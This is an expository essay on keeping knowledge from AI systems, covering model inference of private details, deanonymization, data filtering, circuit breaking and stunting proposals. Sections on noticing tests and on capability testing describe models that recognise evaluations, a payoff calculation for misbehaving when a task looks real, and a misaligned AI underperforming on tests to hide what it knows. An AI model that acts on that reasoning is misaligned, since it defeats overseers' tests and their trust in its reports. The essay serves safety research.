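An AI can also infer a great deal from a text it reads only once. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The writer doesn't name a city, but GPT-4 recognised the manoeuvre as typical of Melbourne.

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours labelling the users' age, sex, income, location and four other attributes by hand. The labellers could search the web and see which forum each comment came from, while the models saw only the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched it 95.2 per cent of the time. Because people made the labels, the test could not measure inferences that people were unable to make.

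Removing the obvious clues gave only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, dates and numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 per cent to 55 per cent. Accuracy roughly halved for the attributes that people found easiest to infer, but fell only from 69 to 62 per cent for the hardest ones. *Beyond PII* (2025) also finds that such tools remove few indirect clues, such as a landmark that gives away a city. More thorough redaction can make the text much less useful. *RedacBench* (2026) compared eleven models as redactors, and the one that removed the largest share of the sensitive information preserved only 37.6 per cent of the harmless information.

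An AI that talks with people can also ask for the clues it lacks. Staab and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4 chat with 20 invented users, also played by GPT-4 and told to reveal nothing private. Still, 59 per cent of the chatbot's guesses about their location, age and sex were correct.

Newer models can often identify the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents full internet access and found that they could match pseudonymous accounts to real people with few mistakes, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a model one text, without internet access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it.

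The largest set of texts consisted of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time. The model had learned about these people from their other writing. It never named a reviewer correctly when it rated itself completely unfamiliar with them, but it succeeded 76 per cent of the time when it gave itself the highest familiarity rating.

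Models also infer things that aren't true. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) studies how twelve models fabricate details about their users, and argues that a model's own check on its inferences is misleading. False inferences can do more harm than true ones, even in an adviser whose knowledge should be limited. Suppose the AI in the running example believes a worthless hunch about which half of the band contains the state. It will claim the next band up about half the time, whatever the state is. Shareholders who trust it lose 0.0193, compared with 0.0113 if the hunch is always right.

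### Noticing a test

One of the facts overseers most want to hide from an AI is whether a task is real or a test. The imperfect-recall scheme described earlier depends on hiding it. But tests often differ from real work in ways a model can detect.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test looked more test-like to it than a randomly chosen real conversation 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that it also differed between test prompts and real ones.

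Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier versions, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. They concluded that the awareness explained only part of the model's improvement. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of the same ability in Claude Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on its behaviour. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices suspicion of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

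A model's ability to recognise tests can make their results hard to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says it is still working on ways to measure and reduce the problem.

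A misaligned AI doesn't need to be certain that a task is real to misbehave. Suppose half of its tasks are tests, and it gains 1 by misbehaving in a real task and loses 3 by misbehaving in a test. Without any clue it behaves well, because it would lose 1 on average by misbehaving. If it has a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time, a task that looks real has only a 20 per cent chance of being a test, and it gains 0.2 on average by misbehaving. The overseers can restore good behaviour by testing more often. If 70 per cent of tasks are tests, a task that looks real has a 37 per cent chance of being one, and the AI behaves well again.

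### What mathematics can bound

No calculation on a signal can add information about what the signal describes, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. An AI that knows only that the state is between 0.2 and 0.4 can do no better than guess 0.3, with an average squared error of 0.0033, however intelligent it is.

This limit applies to all of the AI's knowledge combined, including its background knowledge. Suppose the AI has learned somewhere that the first digit of the state after the decimal point is odd. On its own, this fact is almost useless for guessing the state, since it reduces a person's expected loss only from 0.0833 to 0.0808. But each of the five bands contains one odd digit and one even digit, so the fact reveals which half of the band contains the state. The shareholders' survey did not reveal the half, but the AI now has the information it needs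 to mislead the shareholders.

The background fact can even be useless until the input arrives. In the coded survey described earlier, the manager sees the sum of the state and a secret random number. Neither this coded figure nor the secret number alone gives any information about the state, but together they reveal it exactly.

We can bound how much an input adds to what an AI knows, whatever it knew before. Information theorists measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A survey with five possible results can add at most 2.3 bits. But learning which half of the band contains the state takes only one bit, and longer inputs can add much more. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a page of text could carry a few thousand bits, and 33 are enough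 to single out one person among eight billion. A limit on a document's length is therefore a poor guide to how much the document reveals.

Desai and colleagues show how quickly a model can infer more as it sees more of a text. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two people working on the problem a research paper addressed. When it saw only five keywords on the paper's topic, it named one of the paper's authors 12 per cent of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53 per cent of the time. When it saw the full text and had to name the writer, it was right 76 per cent of the time. Separate pieces of information can also reveal more together than each does alone, which privacy lawyers and researchers call the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) finds that AI research agents often reveal a company's private information through their web searches, and that training them only to do the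 task well makes this worse.

Adding random noise, as in the staff survey about theft described earlier, limits how far an answer can shift an AI's estimate, whatever else the AI knows. Suppose each employee uses a private random device that tells them to answer truthfully three-quarters of the time and to give the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a thief as from anyone else, so it can at most triple the odds that the employee is a thief. An AI that already put the chance at 10 per cent would raise it to 25 per cent, and that answer could not justify a higher figure, however well the AI reasoned. Computer scientists call the general approach differential privacy.

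The guarantee weakens with every answer about the same fact. Ten answers, each with fresh noise, could multiply the odds by more than 59,000. The guarantee also covers only the noisy answers, so if the AI learns about the theft from a police report, the noise in the survey doesn't protect anybody.

### Can testing show the most an AI could infer?

Overseers could test an AI by giving it the limited information and asking what it can work out. If it states the hidden fact, the limit has failed. If it doesn't, they know only that it either failed on that attempt or withheld the answer.

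A model's measured ability to recognise tests depends on the questions researchers ask. Li and colleagues searched for the set of questions that best drew out this ability in each model. A fixed set understated it by up to 8 percentage points, and questions that worked well on one model could be nearly useless on another. Counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested also gives only a minimum, since a model may notice without saying so.

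How much a model can infer also depends on how long it reasons. Desai and colleagues varied how long Fable 5.2 reasoned about Reddit comments from accounts it knew only slightly. Its success rate was 8 per cent at the lowest setting and 38 per cent at the highest. An overseer who tested only at the lowest setting would have missed most of what the model could do.

A test result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, while Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier, identified 17 per cent. Model size is not a reliable guide either. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models usually infer more about people than smaller ones in the same family, but that this pattern does not hold between families.

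A misaligned AI has a further reason to do badly on a test of what it knows. In the running example, an AI that secretly knows the state has an expected loss of 0.0053 while the shareholders believe that it knows only the band. If a test exposes its knowledge, its loss rises to 0.0408. Asking such an AI what it knows is like asking the manager, and its silence is cheap talk too. Self-reports can be useful when a model answers sincerely. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 per cent of the stories by authors it said it knew well, and of fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it said it didn't know.

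Overseers can make it harder for an AI to hide what it can infer by training it on similar questions with known answers. They can also look at its internal activity. Both methods can raise the estimate of what the AI can infer, but they can't prove that nothing remains hidden.

Shareholders who can't rule out hidden knowledge can still leave a margin for it by using fewer bands. The five bands leave no margin, because an AI in the lowest band is exactly indifferent between telling the truth and lying. If the shareholders suspect even slightly that the AI knows the exact state, they lower their response to "second band" by more than their response to "lowest band", and an AI that knows only the band then prefers to lie too. With four equal bands, an AI that knows only the band does strictly better by being honest until the shareholders put the chance of hidden knowledge at about one in five.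 At that point their expected loss is 0.0070, compared with 0.0052 if they were sure that the AI knew only the band. A test that makes hidden knowledge unlikely can therefore be useful even if it doesn't rule it out.

### Facts that cannot be inferred

An AI cannot infer some facts, however capable it is. For example, if a physical device generates a random number after the AI's training ends, and nothing the AI can observe depends on that number, the AI can guess it no better than anyone else. Krähmer's method of secretly choosing among information structures relies on this kind of number. However, an AI agent that can search the shareholders' computers might find the number if it is stored there.

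Private data can be equally safe if nothing else the AI has seen is connected to it. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could not name the author of any of the 91 stories whose writers it didn't know. The protection isn't perfect, because at the highest reasoning setting Fable 5.2 identified about 8 per cent of comments from accounts that it rated unfamiliar. A document kept off the internet may also still be connected to things the AI has seen. The conference reviews had never been public, but the reviewers had published other things in the same style on the same subjects.

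A company's prospects are much more like the reviews than like the random number. They affect its suppliers, customers, job advertisements and share price, and an AI may have read about all of these before it sees the survey.

Overseers can make better use of randomness by inspecting a random sample of an AI's finished work than by running invented tests at random times. The AI may recognise an invented test from its contents, even if the timing is random. It can't recognise which of its real tasks will be inspected, because nobody chooses them until the work is done. The drawback is that by the time an inspection finds misbehaviour, the harm has already happened.

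## What has been tried to keep knowledge from AI systems, and what does it cost?

An AI can't work out a hidden fact if nothing it has seen is connected to that fact. Some researchers have therefore proposed building AI systems that never learn about certain subjects, and others have trained language models this way. Most people who want to withhold knowledge from AI systems want to limit the harm that the AI, or someone using it, could do, whereas the shareholders give the manager a rough survey so that they can believe the manager's reports.

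### Stunting

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "stunting", in which a developer could run an AI on slow hardware, give it little memory or restrict its data. A summary of the chapter by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, gives the example of an AI that can process only facts about peptide chemistry.

Bostrom thought that an AI with too severe a handicap would be just another dull piece of software, while one with too mild a handicap might overcome it. He doubted that developers could tell how narrow a set of data really was, because facts about one subject may be indirect evidence about others. The inference experiments described earlier support this. He also suggested that a very intelligent AI might work out a great deal by pure reasoning, which is plausible for mathematics but not for facts such as which city its developers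 live in.

Bostrom also considered limiting what passes between an AI and the outside world. At the extreme, people would type questions and the AI could answer only yes or no. He was sceptical, because a clever AI might manipulate the people at the keyboard. Limiting an AI's answers also does not make them more honest, as with the five-point scale for the manager's reports.

A 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford proposes finer control, in which developers would control how much information a system takes in while it learns and could restart it from a saved copy so that it kept nothing from earlier tasks. They could then combine several narrow systems, each far better than people in its own field, into a capable system that lacked what it would need to act as a dangerous agent.

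### An AI that knows little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for more research on advanced AI that has no detailed picture of how people think or what they approve of. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking an AI's work. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its public transport. Officials first try the AI on an invented city, and the design looks good and comes with persuasive evidence. If the AI knows nothing about what officials find convincing, a design that looks good probably is good. If it does know, the design may look good only because the AI knows how to convince them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead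 of the subject, and whose marks are then a worse measure of understanding.

Invented numbers can illustrate what the city gains and loses. Suppose good designs always pass the officials' review, while a bad design passes nine times in ten if the AI understands people and one time in ten if it doesn't. Understanding passengers also helps the AI design, so 80 per cent of its designs are good with that knowledge and 60 per cent without it.

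| Outcome | AI understands people | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Good design passes | 80% | 60% |
| Bad design passes | 18% | 4% |
| Officials reject the design | 2% | 36% |
| Chance that a design that passed is good | 82% | 94% |

If the city can ask for only one design, it should prefer the ignorant AI when the harm from a bad system would be more than about 1.4 times the benefit of a good one. If it can keep asking for fresh designs until one passes, the ignorant AI is always the better choice. Kumar and Garrabrant warn, however, that repeatedly rejecting designs and then adjusting the AI gradually selects for an AI whose designs fool the people reviewing them. They expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure on an AI that models its reviewers directly.

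They also consider mistakes in building the AI. Suppose a programmer reverses a sign, so that the AI minimises what it should maximise. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then be useless, but one meant to satisfy human preferences could be terrible, because it would know what people most want to avoid. The restricted inputs in Fudenberg and Liang's hospital example help in a similar way, because a hostile AI can't target the patients whom treatment would harm if it can't identify them.

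*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one such system, called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal activity to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. Without a model of human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick people.

Hubinger doesn't assume this AI would share human aims. He thinks the best possible problem-solver of this kind would probably come into conflict with people, and he hopes that keeping it ignorant of them would make conflict easier to prevent. He also points out that an AI that thinks only about permitted subjects could still design another AI that doesn't.

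### Keeping the tests secret

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, review research that might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction. They agree that models of people are dangerous, because an AI with a detailed enough model of someone could work out what to show or tell that person to make them believe a falsehood. But they list several kinds of safety research that need such models, so they consider who should hold them.

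An independent testing body could keep its most accurate models of people to itself and use them to simulate how a new AI would behave towards people before its release. If the developers had the same models, they could adjust the AI until it passed, whether or not it was safe. This plan would keep from the AI only the knowledge of how the tester will judge it. The drawback is that developers could not use those models to build an AI that understood its users better.

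### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The most detailed public attempt to keep knowledge from language models concerns biological weapons. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. The researchers trained one model on all the text and removed documents about dangerous biology from the text used for the others.

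The researchers first listed key terms and flagged every document containing at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main training text. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document. In the final stage of training, a milder version used a small model to review the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9 per cent to 5 per cent. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

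The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They trained the unfiltered model until it answered half of the four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. On a harder version, in which a model judged each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably lower scores on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading.

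O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model can score well on a test without having the knowledge being tested. Always choosing the longest answer was enough to score 46 per cent on the original questions. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

AI developers have also filtered training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent and left its useful abilities intact. That is a modest cut. On a test where guessing scores 25 per cent, it would lower a model's score from 34 per cent to 31. Several other leading developers have mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found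 that none gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

Filtering may work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests removing individual tokens about medicine from the training data, instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would, and the slowdown was greater in larger models. That is encouraging, because the models people rely on for advice are far larger than those tested.

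### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so developers would prefer to remove knowledge from a finished one. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a leading method of this kind, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering under ordinary questioning, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

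The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. Extra training on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training. They also largely resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Attackers have usually overcome other methods within a few hundred steps. To explain this, O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who found in 2023 that later training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still there.

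The researchers don't claim that filtering is secure. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of further training can probably run thousands more, and a different attack might succeed sooner. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect good material. The harmless questions and documents they used in their own tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Putting the knowledge in the prompt undoes the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only by reading a particular passage. When the prompt included the passage, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking did better because it also stops a model from using such passages, and the two methods together resisted more attacks than either alone. But no model withstood an attack that combined further training with a passage containing the answer.

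The researchers also tried replacing true facts with false ones by training models on invented documents about dangerous biology. This often increased the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the invented text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Text about AI that misbehaves

Filtering seems to be better at removing facts than at removing tendencies. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, filtering toxic or harmful text out of the training data sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into misbehaving. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A tendency to be rude, or to go along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular document.

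An AI's tendency to pursue its own aims may lie somewhere in between. The internet contains many stories and predictions about AI systems that deceive or harm people, and a model trained on them may learn to behave like the AI systems they describe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests this by removing text about AI from some models' training data and adding invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text, to others'. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to questions based on articles.

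| Training text | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% |
| With added documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

Removing text about AI also reduced misaligned answers, but adding good examples reduced them far more. The result is about what models say they would do, which is weaker evidence than what they do in real tasks.

Unlike withholding information, adding good examples is meant to reduce the AI's bias without limiting its knowledge. If training could cut the manager's bias to a tenth of its size, the shareholders would do about as well as with the five-band survey, and the AI could use everything it knew.

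Removing text about how researchers test and control AI systems may also help for a separate reason, because a model that has read it may recognise a test more easily. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, describes early work on training models without such text to see how their behaviour changed. A model trained this way could still find the text with a search engine, and it would be less useful to the researchers who design the tests.

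### What restriction costs

If the AI was trustworthy, any restriction on its knowledge only makes its advice worse. The medicine experiment shows how much worse it could be. The researchers chose to remove medicine because it was a convenient example, but many people want medical advice. Filters also remove harmless material, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little. They acknowledge that this may have changed their models in ways that standard tests don't measure.

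An AI that knows little about people may also misunderstand what they want. Critch and Krueger describe a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a history of severe reactions to it. Her intern knows about the allergy. If he assumed that she knew everything he did, he would have to conclude that she meant to harm the patient or that the allergy had gone away. Because he can guess that she doesn't know, he asks her. An AI adviser that couldn't model its user's mistakes couldn't make that guess. It might also conclude that someone who fails at a task wanted to fail.

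Kumar and Garrabrant accept most of this. They admit that it isn't obvious how to use an AI without human models well, because someone would still have to turn people's vague wishes into exact instructions. They also doubt that such an AI could ever be completely ignorant of people. The task of designing a transport system reveals something about the people it is for, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever wrote it.

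Human supervision adds to the problem, since an AI learns about people when they correct it. But in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation that Bensinger (2021) edited and published, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah argued that human oversight of an AI's reasoning could make it much safer. He thought anyone working with an AI that had hardly any model of people was far less likely to succeed.

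Hubinger sees a drawback specific to STEM AI. People may want their first advanced AI to help make the next one safe, and an AI that can't think about people can't help with that. It might even make things worse by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no safer.

Competition makes each of these drawbacks harder to accept. Suppose an unrestricted adviser is worth 100 a year to a company and a restricted one is worth 90. The restriction prevents harm that averages 30 a year, but only 5 of that would fall on the company. The company will buy the unrestricted adviser, although the restricted one would leave society as a whole better off by 20. Developers who sell to such companies have little reason to offer the restriction unless a law requires it or their rivals offer it too.

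Companies in 2026 also make withholding harder by giving AI agents search engines, internal documents, email and the ability to run programs, because agents can do little without them. Each tool can supply information the developer left out of the training data, just as the passages in the prompt did for O'Brien and colleagues' models. An agent that reads a manager's email also learns a good deal about what the manager wants to hear.

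### What the defenders reply

O'Brien and colleagues answer the point about search tools by arguing that anyone who can give an AI a search engine could search themselves, so the AI adds little. That is a fair answer if the worry is that people will misuse the AI, but it doesn't help if the AI itself is misaligned, because then the AI gains from whatever it finds.

Another reply is to restrict knowledge by task. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous science, then connect it to a database on the subject only when it is working for trusted users. A medical researcher would then get better-informed advice on the subject than a stranger would. Shah, despite his doubts about avoiding human models, favours steering AI systems towards work such as physics and engineering, which needs little understanding of people, and away from sales and marketing.

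Defenders also argue that a restriction doesn't have to last. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares such methods to slowing down AI research, which gives people time to look for a better solution. On this view, the danger is that a less careful developer's unrestricted AI will overtake the restricted one. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a restricted AI could be almost as useful as one that shared its user's aims, or could help people reach a more stable situation. O'Brien makes a similar case for filtering, and thinks that several simple measures together could "buy us some safety".

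Kumar and Garrabrant argue that developers should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea, and should decide early. They thought that an AI trained in an artificial world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained their leading systems mainly on human text.

### How far the theory applies

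The table sets out what each method withholds and whether it would give people more reason to believe the AI.

| Method | What the AI lacks | Main harm it targets | Makes the AI more believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunting | Data, speed or memory | Dangerous plans by the AI | No |
| No human models | Knowledge of people | Manipulation, fooling reviewers | Yes |
| STEM AI | Everything but science, engineering and mathematics | Manipulation | Partly |
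| Secret test models | Knowledge of how testers judge it | Gaming safety tests | Yes, in tests |
| Filtering hazardous science | Knowledge useful for weapons | Misuse by people | No |
| Filtering text about AI | Stories about AI, facts about tests | Misbehaviour, gaming safety tests | Partly |

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about checking comes closest to the theory, but it resembles Krähmer's secret bands more than the five-band survey. An AI that knows nothing about its reviewers may still have reasons to mislead them, but it doesn't know which falsehoods they would believe. This protection, like the secret bands, fails if the AI learns what its reviewers find plausible.

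Bostrom's dilemma also has a counterpart in the running example, where the shareholders do best if the manager can tell apart exactly five bands. The shareholders can calculate that number from the manager's bias, but nobody has a formula for how much chemistry an AI can safely learn, and the safe amount would change as AI systems improved.

The shareholders gain from the manager's ignorance only because they know about it. Similarly, AI developers who don't disclose what they have filtered may still prevent some misuse, but they give users no reason to trust the AI more. They may even mislead users, who can't tell whether an answer on a filtered subject comes from knowledge or a guess.

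Filtering could still help people apply the theory, because an AI's background knowledge can defeat the purpose of giving it only a rough survey. A developer could remove a narrow subject from the training data, and the user could then decide how much to tell the AI about it for each task. This is more practical for a specialised science, whose facts appear in relatively few documents, than for a company's prospects.

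None of the training experiments measured whether a model's advice became more honest when it knew less. Other researchers could test this with the models O'Brien and colleagues have published, some trained on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They could give both kinds of model the same reason to exaggerate, supply each with either a rough or an exact finding on the subject that was filtered out, and ask for advice. Comparing the advice with the findings would show whether models advise more honestly when given rough findings, and whether that depends on what they already know.
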